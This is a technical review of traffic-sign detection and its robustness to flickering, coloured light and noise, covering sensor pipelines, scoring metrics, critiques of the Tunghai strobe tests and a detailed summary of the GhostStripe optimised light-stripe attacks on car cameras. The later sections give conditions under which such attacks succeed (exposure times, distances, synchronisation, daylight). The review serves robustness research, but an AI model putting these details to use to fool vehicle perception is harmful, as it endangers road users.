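# Robustness of Traffic-Sign Detectors to Strobes, Coloured Light and Noise

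## How traffic-sign detectors work and how they are scored

Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that reads road signs from camera images. The camera usually sits behind the windscreen near the rear-view mirror, and the recognised sign appears on the instrument panel, the central screen or a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Often the system only informs the driver, though some systems, including Tesla's, also react to the sign automatically. Carmakers introduced the function around 2008 to read speed limits, and it is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen offered camera-based sign recognition.

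Neural networks read the signs, and they make very few mistakes on clean test images. Their results get worse when the light flickers or changes colour, or when the image is noisy. How much worse, and whether it matters on a road, depends on what happens to an image before it reaches the network and on what the scores measure.

### From the lens to the dashboard

Light reflected from a traffic sign passes through the camera's lens and lands on the sensor, a grid of up to millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements register how much light arrives but not its colour, so the manufacturer covers them with a mosaic of colour filters. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of camera systems in autonomous vehicles, describes the usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, which repeats a block of four filters: one red, one blue and two green. Automotive sensors sometimes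 replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones, which let in more light but lose colour information.

A circuit then turns the collected light into numbers. Many sensors do this row by row, which is called a rolling shutter and becomes important under flickering light. Car cameras often produce high-dynamic-range images, either by using several light-sensitive elements per pixel or by merging exposures of the same scene taken with different settings.

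An image signal processor turns the sensor's output into a picture that a detector can use. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) sets out the conventional order of its steps. The processor subtracts the sensor's built-in offset, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), and then reduces noise. White balance rescales the red, green and blue channels so that a grey surface comes out grey whatever the colour of the light, and a small matrix corrects the sensor's own colour bias. Finally, tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of an ordinary image file. Manufacturers vary all these steps and keep much of the detail private.

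These steps can make a disturbance that enters through the lens look quite different by the time it reaches the detector. White balance can cancel part of a colour cast, and noise reduction can remove some of the noise. An experimenter who edits a finished image file bypasses all of these steps. Software also measures the finished image and adjusts the exposure and gain for the images that follow, so a burst of bright light in one frame can change the next few.

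The detector receives the finished image, perhaps shrunk or cropped, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("speed limit 60") and a confidence score. In a car it does this many times for the same sign. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give the size of a sign 200 metres away as about 10 by 10 pixels. The sign's image grows as the car approaches, slowly at first and then very fast. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one physical sign, so the system can discard a false alarm that appears in only one frame and keep track of a sign when the detector misses it for a frame.

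The last step is to display the sign on the dashboard, and the timing depends on the type of sign. In the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared only as the car drove past the sign, whereas a stop sign appeared beforehand. Some cars also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position. A wrong output on one image is therefore not the same as a wrong sign on the dashboard, and nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns wrong outputs on single images.

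### Detectors and classifiers

A traffic-sign classifier takes an image that contains one sign and little else, and returns the sign's class. A traffic-sign detector takes an image of the whole street scene, draws a box round each sign it finds and names its class. Because a detector has to find signs as well as classify them, it can make two errors that a classifier can't: it can miss a sign, or it can mistake another object, such as a billboard, for one.

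An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers and posters that made a classifier misread stop signs. They cropped each sign out of the photograph and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same images and videos through two standard detectors, and both found the doctored signs about as well as genuine ones. They argued that a tight crop removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector never places its own box perfectly, so it passes the pattern to its internal classifier shifted and rescaled.

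Lu and colleagues added that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector. That has since changed. Wang and colleagues list six works from 2017 to 2024 that used patches or posters to hide real signs from recognition models or to make false ones appear. But a result on cropped signs still can't be assumed to hold for a detector until someone tests the detector.

Detectors come in two main designs. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one. In Faster R-CNN, the best-known example, one network proposes the regions, and further layers adjust each box and assign its class, as *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020) describes. A one-stage detector predicts all boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. The YOLO ("you only look once") family made this approach popular.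 An early version divided a 448-by-448-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid, and each cell predicted boxes and classes for objects near it.

The single pass saves time because the network doesn't recompute the same features for every proposed region. It also gives each prediction access to the wider scene, an advantage that *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) emphasises. Because pixels outside a box can influence the network's predictions inside it, light that falls beside a sign may matter in interference tests as well as light that falls on it.

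Two-stage detectors are reputed to be slower and more accurate than one-stage detectors. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the one-stage YOLO lost small, distant stop signs well before the two-stage Faster R-CNN did, though both programs are now very old. *Simulated Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) from Tunghai University in Taiwan, describes the main experiments on strobes, coloured light and noise, which use YOLOv5, a one-stage detector.

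### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A classifier is scored by counting the pictures it labels correctly. Scoring a detector also requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The standard measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

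The same position error in pixels lowers intersection over union (IoU) more for a small sign than for a large one. If the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low, the boxes share 8 × 8 = 64 pixels and together cover 136, so the IoU is 0.47. The same error on a sign of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92. With the common threshold of 0.5, the small, distant sign counts as missed and the large, near one as found.

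Once the threshold is fixed, every prediction is a hit or a false alarm, and every real sign without a hit is a miss. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, or hits / (hits + false alarms). Recall is the share of real signs that the detector found, or hits / (hits + misses). Lazar and colleagues also use an "object miss ratio", which is one minus recall.

In a made-up test set with 20 signs, a detector reports 18 boxes. Fifteen are on a sign and have the right label, and two are on shop fronts. The last is correctly placed on a "speed limit 80" sign but labelled "speed limit 60". Strict scoring counts this error as both a false alarm and a missed sign, so the totals are 15 hits, 3 false alarms and 5 misses. The operator can raise the confidence cut-off so that the detector reports only boxes with a high score.

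| Confidence cut-off | Boxes reported | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| High | 12 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The same network produced both rows, so a single pair of precision and recall figures is not very informative without the cut-off. Researchers therefore sweep the cut-off from high to low, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. That area is the average precision for one class of sign, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

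The score also depends on the overlap threshold. For mAP@0.5, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5, while the protocol of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. For the same model, Lazar and colleagues report 0.86 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.73 at 0.75 and 0.65 on the ten-threshold average. A disturbance that only makes the boxes slightly less accurate can therefore lower the stricter scores even if the detector still finds and names the same signs.

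The network also attaches a confidence score to each prediction. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that 90% of such predictions are right; this has to be checked against data. Interference may also lower the confidence without changing which sign the network predicts. If the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.5, the detector no longer reports the sign, even though the network's best guess is still correct.

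Lin and colleagues describe recall as the accuracy of deciding whether an object is a traffic sign at all, and precision as the accuracy of then naming it. Neither description matches the standard formulas, in which a misnamed sign lowers both. YOLOv5 computes standard precision and recall, so their figures are probably standard too and only the descriptions are wrong. They grade each class of sign as good when the values exceed 0.8, average from 0.5 to 0.8 and poor below 0.5. Because they report values at a single confidence cut-off rather than a curve, a "poor" grade can reflect lower confidence as easily as a failure to recognise the signs.

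### Cropped signs and whole street scenes

The Tunghai detector was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a dataset for classifiers. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built it from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. Each drive past a sign gave 5 to 250 images of it. The team dropped signs with fewer than 30 images, took 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign, and kept 43 classes. They also put all images of the same physical sign in either the training set or the test set, because near-duplicates in both would inflate any model's test score.

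The official GTSRB set has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same total, 51,839, while the original article gives one more. Lin and colleagues report 39,544 training images and 10,320 test images, but their two training subsets add up to 39,577, which matches neither training count. The discrepancy in the training data is small, but the test set is over two thousand images short, which makes it unsafe to compare the Tunghai scores with other published GTSRB results.

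On clean GTSRB images, the problem has looked nearly solved for a long time. In the 2011 competition, the best system, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the average one. The leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, later reached 99.71%. A single yellow-centred right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning system's errors in 2011. The system got it wrong in images so overexposed that most of the yellow had washed out. People generally have no trouble with this kind of sign, because its shape is unique.

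Every GTSRB picture contains exactly one sign, with a border that the Institut für Neuroinformatik specifies as 10% around the sign and at least five pixels. If 10% means a tenth of the sign's width on each side, a sign 100 pixels wide sits in a picture 120 pixels wide and covers roughly 70% of it.

A network learns whatever regularities its training data contain. If every training picture holds one sign, and the correct box always runs close to the picture's edges, the network can do very well by always predicting one large box and learning only to name the sign. It then has a detector's architecture but works in practice as a classifier, because it hasn't learned to search for signs. Without training pictures of streets that have no signs, it also can't learn that a red awning is not a prohibition sign, and a test on similar crops won't reveal the mistake because they contain no awnings.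 *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* describes calibrating the range of sign sizes used in training to the camera, by finding the smallest and largest signs in a few of its images.

In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013), from the same Bochum group, presented a companion set for the harder task of detection. The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB) has 900 complete road scenes of 1360 by 800 pixels, with 1,206 signs in total. Each scene contains zero to six signs, according to Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*. The signs measure 16 to 128 pixels along the longer edge, so the smallest fills about 0.02% of the picture and the largest about 1.5%, compared with 70% in GTSRB. The benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.6 and scores the detection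 step on its own, partly because the group thought that naming well-cropped signs could be regarded as a solved problem.

GTSDB is tiny by current standards. Lazar and colleagues worked with 142 million annotated objects from more than 60 countries. In one of their comparisons, a model trained on a public European dataset scored an average precision of 0.55 on that dataset's own test images and 0.38 on the Qualcomm images, although both collections used the same sensor configuration. A change of roads and signs, without any interference, was enough to lower the score by nearly a third, which is a useful yardstick for the results in the rest of this report.

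### Three kinds of disturbance

**Simple interference** is a disturbance that the tester picks without using the model to find the most damaging pattern, such as a colour, a set of stripes or a level of random noise. The strobe, colour and noise tests at Tunghai are all of this kind, even though the paper's title calls them adversarial attacks. Such tests measure how far performance falls, on average, as a given disturbance grows. The decline is usually gradual. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), three recent YOLO models and RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, all lost mAP steadily on everyday photographs as the artificial corruption became more severe. A gradual decline doesn't show that a detector would withstand a pattern chosen to do the most damage, because these tests don't search for one.

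In an **optimised attack**, the attacker uses a model to work out which changes push its output towards an error, and keeps adjusting the pattern until the error occurs. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign undetectable, from appearing attacks, which produce a detection where there is no sign. An attacker without access to a car's own model has to develop the pattern on a substitute and hope that it also works on the car's. Optimised attacks test the worst case, which is whether any pattern within stated limits can cause a failure. The results are little guide to everyday reliability, since such patterns don't turn up on roads by chance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) similarly excludes adversarial robustness because its nature and objectives differ fundamentally from those of tests with ordinary image corruption.

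**Natural degradation** covers the effects of weather, ageing and time of day on signs and images. Testing for it shows how often a system will fail in normal driving, which a road authority would want to know first. Good data are hard to get. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) grades damage such as fading, dents and warping, but 300 of its 706 damaged signs were intact until the researchers aged them artificially. The GLARE dataset covers sun glare, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, found that the glare in that dataset is mostly in the sky and seldom on the sign.

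Darkness is better studied, and the findings seem to conflict. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only on daytime pictures of Indian signs did far worse on real night scenes, and that adding night images to the training data closed the gap. Lazar and colleagues, by contrast, report that their system missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. But their system was trained on night scenes, combines the camera with LiDAR (a laser scanner that supplies its own light), and follows each sign over many frames. Signs are also made to reflect headlights, so they stand out against a dark background, and cars tend to go slower at night, which gives the tracker more frames per sign. Even so, Lazar and colleagues treat the night figure as a lower bound, because the people who checked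 the recordings had trouble spotting distant signs in the dark.

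## Strobe light falling on a sign

A lamp that switches on and off a hundred times a second looks steady to a person. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, put the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 flashes per second. A rolling-shutter camera can record the same lamp as light and dark bands across the picture. If the lamp shines on a traffic sign, the bands appear on the sign, and a network trained only on evenly lit signs has to recognise the sign despite them.

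Not every flickering lamp does this. The result depends mostly on how fast the lamp flickers, how long each row collects light and how many sensor rows the sign covers. A short calculation combines all three, and it is worth doing before looking at any accuracy figures.

### How flicker becomes bands

In a rolling-shutter sensor, every row collects light for the same exposure time, but each row starts slightly later than the one above it, by a delay called the row readout time. The car camera that Guo and colleagues used has 1,088 rows and a delay of 30 microseconds, so its last row starts about 33 milliseconds after its first. A lamp that flickers 120 times a second goes through nearly four cycles in that time, so the picture has nearly four light and four dark bands, stacked from top to bottom.

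Guo and colleagues write this as an integral. Let r be the row readout time, T the exposure time, and f(t) the lamp's brightness at time t, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). Row number v starts collecting light at time v·r and stops at v·r + T, so on average it receives this share of the lamp's full brightness:

g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t = v·r to t = v·r + T

The brightness of the pixel at position u in row v is then

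I(u, v) = A(u, v) + L(u, v) · g(v)

A is the picture the camera would take by the surrounding light alone, and L is the picture it would take by the lamp alone, lit steadily at full power. The share g depends on the row but not on the position along it, so flicker can only make bands parallel to the rows. The same formula holds for red, green and blue separately, so a lamp that changes colour makes coloured stripes.

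The spacing of the bands follows directly. If the lamp flickers F times a second, g repeats each time the starting moment moves on by 1/F seconds. Every row adds r seconds, so one light band and one dark band together take up

1 / (F × r) rows.

Many lamps on a 60 Hz mains supply flicker at 120 Hz, because their brightness peaks twice in each mains cycle. If a camera takes 20 microseconds to read out each row, the bands from such a lamp are 1 / (120 × 0.00002), or about 417 rows, apart. A nearby sign that covers 600 rows shows almost one and a half cycles, so the bands are obvious. A distant sign 60 rows tall covers only 14% of a cycle, so it looks nearly evenly lit or, at worst, has a single change of brightness from top to bottom. If the lamp brightens and dims smoothly, the brightness across the distant sign varies by about 5% of the full swing when the sign is centred on a peak. When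 it is centred halfway between peak and trough, the brightness varies by 44%, which is visible as a gradient but not as a set of stripes.

Over several frames, the distant sign may brighten and dim as a whole. At 30 frames a second, a 120 Hz lamp completes exactly four cycles per frame, so the bands stay in place. A 100 Hz lamp, which is usual on Europe's 50 Hz supply, completes three and a third, so the bands shift by a third of a cycle between frames.

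Faster flicker puts the bands closer together. The 2023 survey *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* describes LED experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the dark bands were wide under slow flicker and narrow under fast flicker.

A long exposure works against the bands. Each row averages the lamp's light over the time T, and rows that lie close together share most of that time. With 20-microsecond rows and an exposure of 1/1000 second, the edge of a band spreads over 50 rows. If the exposure lasts exactly one flicker cycle, every row collects the same total and the bands disappear. For a lamp whose brightness follows a sine wave, the fraction of the band contrast that survives is |sin(πFT) / (πFT)|, which gives these values:

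| Exposure time | Flicker at 120 Hz (bands 417 rows apart) | Flicker at 1,200 Hz (bands 42 rows apart) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 s | 0% | 0% |
| 1/250 s | 66% | 4% |
| 1/500 s | 91% | 13% |
| 1/1000 s | 98% | 16% |
| 1/2000 s | 99% | 50% |
| 1/4000 s | nearly 100% | 86% |

A lamp that switches sharply and is on for half of each cycle produces bands at full contrast until the exposure is longer than half a cycle. The contrast then falls, reaching zero when the exposure lasts one whole cycle. Slow flicker keeps its contrast at most exposures but makes bands too wide to stripe a distant sign, while fast flicker makes bands of the right size, but an ordinary exposure blurs most of them away.

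Surrounding light also reduces the contrast between the bands. A strobe only adds light, so the darkest band is as bright as the sign would be with the lamp off. If the lamp at full power puts as much light on the sign as all other sources combined, the contrast (the difference between the bands' brightness divided by the sum) is one third. If it puts a tenth as much, the contrast is about 5%.

Finally, most networks work on a reduced copy of the picture, which merges neighbouring rows. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues shrank phone photographs from 3,024 rows to about 250 for their classifier, merging about twelve rows into one. If a lamp flickers faster than the sensor reads those twelve rows, the flicker leaves no trace in the image the network receives, even though the sensor recorded it. HDR fusion adds another complication because it combines exposures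 in which the bands have different strengths.

### Stripes pasted over cropped signs

The first Tunghai strobe test, published in April 2025 as *Simulated Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated the strobe digitally. Lin and colleagues laid a translucent image of light and dark areas over pictures from GTSRB and ran their YOLOv5 detector on the result. The detector's precision and recall were both above 0.9 on clean pictures. With the overlay, both fell below 0.5 for all 43 kinds of sign, which put every kind in the "poor" class.

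That is a very large drop, and Lin and colleagues themselves describe the overlay as an ideal case that an experiment would struggle to reproduce. The band arithmetic suggests how much of a struggle. Suppose that an overlay puts four dark bands on a sign 60 rows tall. The bands are then 15 rows apart, and with 20-microsecond rows the lamp would have to flicker more than 3,000 times a second. A camera with an exposure of 1/1000 second would record those bands at about 8% of their full contrast. (Four bands is only an illustration, since the paper gives no figures for the number, width or opacity of its bands.)

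An overlay also gets the number of stripes on a sign wrong. If an experimenter stretches the same striped image over every crop, small and large signs get the same number of stripes. Under a real strobe, the lamp and the sensor determine how many pixel rows separate the stripes, so a sign collects more of them as the car gets closer. GTSRB's range of sign sizes is an advantage, but stretching the overlay discards the size information.

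Blending dark bands straight into an image file can easily simulate a far stronger strobe than intended, because image files store brightness on a curve rather than in proportion to light. Halving the pixel values in a finished image corresponds to cutting the light to about 22%, and in daylight a strobe would rarely supply the other 78% of the light on a sign. Sayles and colleagues undid the curve, using the standard exponent of 2.2, before adding their simulated bands.

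The paper also attributes the strobe effect to slower shutter speeds, which is backwards. The integral shows that a slower shutter averages the flicker away. This error doesn't affect the April scores, because an overlay involves no shutter. It would matter a great deal to anyone who used the paper to choose the exposure for a physical test.

The April result is decent evidence that a YOLOv5 model trained on clean crops performs poorly on heavily striped images, but very weak evidence that a flickering lamp would produce such striping.

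### Forty photographs of one speed-limit sign

The second test used real light. In *Comparison of Attacks on Traffic Sign Detection Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (December 2025), Lin and Chen lit a 30 km/h sign with an LED tube and photographed it with a phone. They took five photographs at each of eight shutter speeds from 1/250 to 1/12,000 second (the paper gives the number of speeds as four but lists eight). The band fell in a different place in each of the five, such as the opening of the "3" or the middle of the "0". They tested YOLOv5 and a convolutional neural network classifier, both trained on GTSRB, on all 40 photographs.

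The classifier named the sign correctly in 67.5% of the photographs, or 27 out of 40. YOLOv5 managed 45%, or 18 out of 40.

Lin and Chen then split the 40 photographs into two groups of 20 at a shutter speed of 1/2000 second. Their text gives YOLOv5 an accuracy of 45% at the faster speeds and 70% at the slower ones. Those figures can't both be right if the overall accuracy is 45%, because 9 correct answers out of 20 and 14 out of 20 make 23 out of 40, or 57.5%. The results table gives 45% for both groups, which is consistent with 45% overall. The paper's conclusion gives a third set of figures, 65% for the classifier and 50% for YOLOv5.

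The table's version is almost certainly the correct one, and the confidence scores support it. The paper averages confidence over correct answers only. The second table, on coloured and white light, shows this because its overall averages come out right only if each group is weighted by its number of correct answers. For YOLOv5 under the strobe, the two groups averaged 40.1% and 37.4%, and the overall average is 38.8%. That fits nine correct answers in each group, whereas nine and fourteen would give about 38.5%.

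The classifier's confidence of 96.8% covers only the 27 photographs it got right. Its confidence on the 13 it got wrong isn't reported, though that figure matters more for a car.

Shutter speed hardly affected the classifier (65% against 70%) and did not affect YOLOv5. This is roughly what we would expect even if short exposures sharpen the bands, as claimed. Lin and Chen give the tube's flicker as 60 Hz, but even at 120 Hz, a smooth flicker would keep two thirds of its contrast at their slowest shutter speed and at least 98% at 1/1000 second and faster. Nearly all the photographs therefore had strong bands, and the comparison had little chance of finding an effect. Faster shutter speeds did reduce the amount of light in the picture, leaving very little at 1/12,000 second.

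In the same paper, Lin and Chen also flashed white LEDs at 30 to 120 Hz and used shutter speeds as slow as 1/60 second, so this comparison does include exposures long enough to average out some of the flicker. The classifier got every photograph right at the slower shutter speeds and 65% at the faster ones, while YOLOv5 scored 70% and 60%. Higher scores at slower shutter speeds are expected, though the slower photographs were also better exposed. YOLOv5 scored between 40% and 80% across the flash rates, but there were only ten photographs at each rate, so each one changed the score by ten points.

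The main weakness of both tests is the lack of a control: Lin and Chen report no score for the same sign, phone and shutter speeds under steady light. The bands may have caused YOLOv5 to fail on 22 of the 40 strobe photographs, but some of those failures may have occurred because the photographs were dark, or because a model trained on tight crops of German signs had trouble with any phone picture. The margin of error is also wide with one sign and 40 photographs, and photographs that differ only in the position of a band are hardly independent.

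The two scores also don't support the paper's conclusion that the classifier is the better choice for real traffic. The classifier always picks one of 43 names, whereas YOLOv5 reports nothing when its confidence is below the cut-off. YOLOv5's average confidence was below 40% even when it was right, so its score depends heavily on a cut-off that the paper doesn't state. A cut-off of 50% would probably have removed most of its 18 correct answers.

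The direction of the bands also limits how well the photographs represent what a car camera would record. The five band positions run from left to right across the sign, which suggests that the bands are vertical, as they are when a phone is held with its sensor rows running vertically. A car camera with horizontal rows produces horizontal bands, which hide different parts of a numeral.

### Stripes designed to mislead

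Most of the stronger work on flicker concerns optimised attacks. This work began outside traffic, when Sayles and colleagues tested a general image classifier on everyday objects. In their best-known example, modulated light made the classifier label a coffee mug as perfume. In physical tests, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 84% of photographs, across a range of camera angles and distances. The method can produce only some wrong labels, because light from a lamp can add only translucent stripes, each of one colour. Sayles and colleagues had to search for the labels that such stripes could produce, and for a rifle, the third-best label worked in only 35% of simulated images. They expected the method to be useful mainly in dim or controlled indoor light.

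A year later, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *MLIA*, applied modulated LED light to traffic-sign recognition. Both Tunghai papers cite that work as a starting point, although their tests dropped the optimisation and kept only the flicker.

*Blinding Lights*, a 2024 poster by Domeke, MohajerAnsari and Pesé, considers flickering streetlights instead of a special lamp. They ran a stop-sign detector in a driving simulator at night, and its average confidence was below 0.2 at each of four flicker rates. It was 0.31 in clear weather and close to zero under cloud. A simulator's camera normally renders the whole frame at one instant, so it produces bright frames and dark frames where a rolling shutter would produce bands. The results are therefore about signs that go dark.

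Guo and colleagues' 2024 study of their GhostStripe system is the most informative of these studies because it used a real car on a real road. The team used a camera model that the Chinese company Baidu specifies for its Apollo self-driving platform and mounted it behind the windscreen. They drove towards a full-size stop sign at about 10 km/h, in daytime under partly cloudy skies, while coloured LEDs lit the sign. A YOLO detector found the sign in each frame and cropped it, and a separate classifier identified it. The classifier had scored 95.35% on the GTSRB test set. It had also made no mistakes on the team's own recordings without flicker, a control that the Tunghai photographs lack.

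The team compared several kinds of light, the two simplest of which are called "random" and "primitive". "Random" light produces coloured stripes at random, with no optimisation. "Primitive" light, despite its name, uses the method of Sayles and colleagues, in which a computer optimises a pattern to mislead the classifier wherever it falls on the sign. It lacks only synchronisation with the camera, so its stripes roll through the picture from frame to frame.

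GhostStripe adds the synchronisation and has two versions. The first keeps the stripes still by matching the camera's frame rate, and adjusts them to the sign's changing size as the car approaches, but it can't control where on the sign they fall. The second also detects when each frame begins, using a sensor that Guo and colleagues had to attach to the camera's wiring inside the car. The averages below are for patterns designed with full access to the classifier.

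| Light on the stop sign | Frames with a wrong label | Frames with the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | almost none | almost none |
| Optimised stripes, not synchronised ("primitive") | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, first version | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe, second version | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |
| Second version, without adjustment to the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |

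The last column matters because a car doesn't act on single frames. Guo and colleagues assumed that a sensible system would detect a sign whose label keeps changing, and would then hand control to the driver or stop safely. The unsynchronised pattern caused the classifier to mislabel the sign in more than half of the frames, but the labels varied widely within any 1.5-second period. The synchronised versions held one wrong label for longer. In the best runs, the first version kept the sign on a single wrong label in 94% of frames and the second in 97%.

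Results varied widely between runs. The first version misled the classifier in a mean of 81.5% of frames and a median of 96.8%, so it worked almost throughout in at least half of the runs but did much worse in some others. The difference depended on where the stripes settled.

The attack did not require full access to the classifier. When Guo and colleagues could only submit images and see the resulting labels, the first version still caused wrong labels in 73.4% of frames, and the second produced its chosen label in 82.4%. The attack was less effective against a classifier that they hadn't used to design it. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, an extended account of the same project, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) passed the recorded signs to a classifier with a different architecture. The second version lost most of its ability to produce a chosen label, while the first kept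 more of its effect because any wrong label counted as a success.

Misreading rates also varied by sign. In stationary tests from 16 metres, the first version caused misreadings in 92.3% of frames for a 30 km/h sign and 89.8% for a stop sign, but only 54.8% for a yield sign. In tests without access to the inside of the classifier, the yield figure dropped to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sign's shape, an inverted triangle that no other sign shares. Stripes can obscure a "3" so that it looks like an "8", but they have little effect on a triangle.

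The first row in the table is probably the most important for the robustness of sign recognition in general. Random stripes are the only one of these conditions that counts as simple interference, and they had almost no effect on the road and rarely changed the label in the team's computer simulations. This seems at odds with the Tunghai photographs, where recognition failed in a third to a half of cases with an undesigned flicker.

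There are several possible explanations, and the published data aren't enough to choose between them. The Tunghai lamp may have supplied most of the light on the sign, and so made much darker bands than LEDs can make in daylight. A 30 km/h sign may also be easier to misclassify, because it differs from some other speed-limit signs by only one digit, whereas a stop sign has its own shape and a word on it. Or the Tunghai models may have been poor at recognising signs in phone photographs even without the strobe. Retaking the same 40 photographs under a steady lamp would easily test this last explanation.

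### Exposure time, daylight and distance

Guo and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time, mostly on an indoor one-tenth-scale model road. Their results closely match the arithmetic.

With exposures of 1/750 second or shorter, the second version produced its chosen label at a high rate at every distance tested. At 1/500 second it worked only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250 second it failed to produce that label at any distance, although it could still cause other wrong labels close up. Sayles and colleagues had found a similar pattern with coffee mugs, with about 94% success at 1/750 second or shorter and none at exposures longer than 1/250 second.

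The reason is the height of the blur relative to the sign. This camera takes 30 microseconds per row, so an exposure of 1/750 second spreads the edge of a stripe over 44 rows, one of 1/500 second over 67 rows, and one of 1/250 second over 133. The sign's height in rows is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance, times the number of rows per millimetre of sensor. A stop sign 75 centimetres across is about 300 rows tall at 10 metres, 170 at 17.5 metres and 94 at 32 metres. At 1/250 second, the blur is therefore taller than the whole sign from about 23 metres outwards, and no pattern of separate stripes can survive. In these tests, producing the chosen label seems to have required a sign at least two or three times as tall as the blur.

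The same calculation shows that ordinary lamps have little in common with GhostStripe. Mains flicker at 120 Hz makes bands 278 rows apart on this camera, so a stop sign 10 metres away would show about one cycle, and a more distant one only part of a cycle.

The effect also weakened with distance on the road. When the camera first picked up the sign, at around 32 metres, the classifier misread it in 77.6% of frames and gave the chosen label in 46.7%. Within 25 metres, those rates rose above 97% and 80%. This is partly because the LEDs' light is dimmer at a distance and partly because fewer rows cover a more distant sign. Guo and colleagues later isolated the second cause by changing the lens on another camera. A shorter focal length made the sign smaller in the picture and reduced the effect. Speed made no noticeable difference between 10 and 30 km/h, but nobody tested typical driving speeds.

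Brighter surroundings weakened the effect, as expected if the lamp can only add to the light already there. The road tests succeeded under partly cloudy skies, but Guo and colleagues expected direct sun, which usually exceeds 100,000 lux on a sign, to overwhelm a lamp of this sort. Their first tests used matte signs. When they added a stop sign with reflective sheeting, of the kind road authorities use, the effect in bright light fell off faster with distance. One likely reason is that such a sign reflects light in a narrower range of directions, so less of the lamp's light reached the camera.

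In bright daylight the camera also shortens its exposure, which sharpens any bands, but the daylight makes them fainter. At dusk the lamp supplies more of the light, but the camera exposes for longer and blurs the bands. Guo and colleagues, whose road tests ended at five in the afternoon, argue that a camera on a moving car needs exposures below 1/500 second anyway to avoid motion blur. That seems fair for daytime but is doubtful at night, when a usable picture may require a longer exposure and therefore some blur.

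### The detector still found the sign

In all of these road tests, the flicker made the classifier mislabel signs but had almost no effect on the detector. Guo and colleagues compared the detector's boxes with and without the flicker and found an average overlap (IoU) of about 0.94. They then used the boxes from the flickering frames to crop the sign from clean frames, and the classifier labelled every crop correctly. The wrong labels therefore came entirely from the stripes inside the boxes.

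This was partly because the search for a harmful pattern had targeted only the classifier. In the extended account from 2025, Guo and colleagues targeted the detector directly, searching for stripes that would stop YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from finding a stop sign in the full street scene. They simulated the attack by drawing the stripes into video of an approaching sign, and counted a frame as a success if the detector did not report a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.25. These stripes worked less well than those against the classifier, and needed shorter exposures and distances. Guo and colleagues conclude that fooling a detector that processes the whole scene requires sharper stripes.

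This seems to contradict the April test at Tunghai, where YOLOv5 had a recall below 0.5 for all 43 kinds of sign, because the two studies count different things. GhostStripe's detector only located the sign, and another network classified it. The Tunghai detector did both. YOLOv5 multiplies its score for the presence of an object by its class score before it applies the cut-off, so stripes that only make the class uncertain can turn a correctly placed box into a missed sign.

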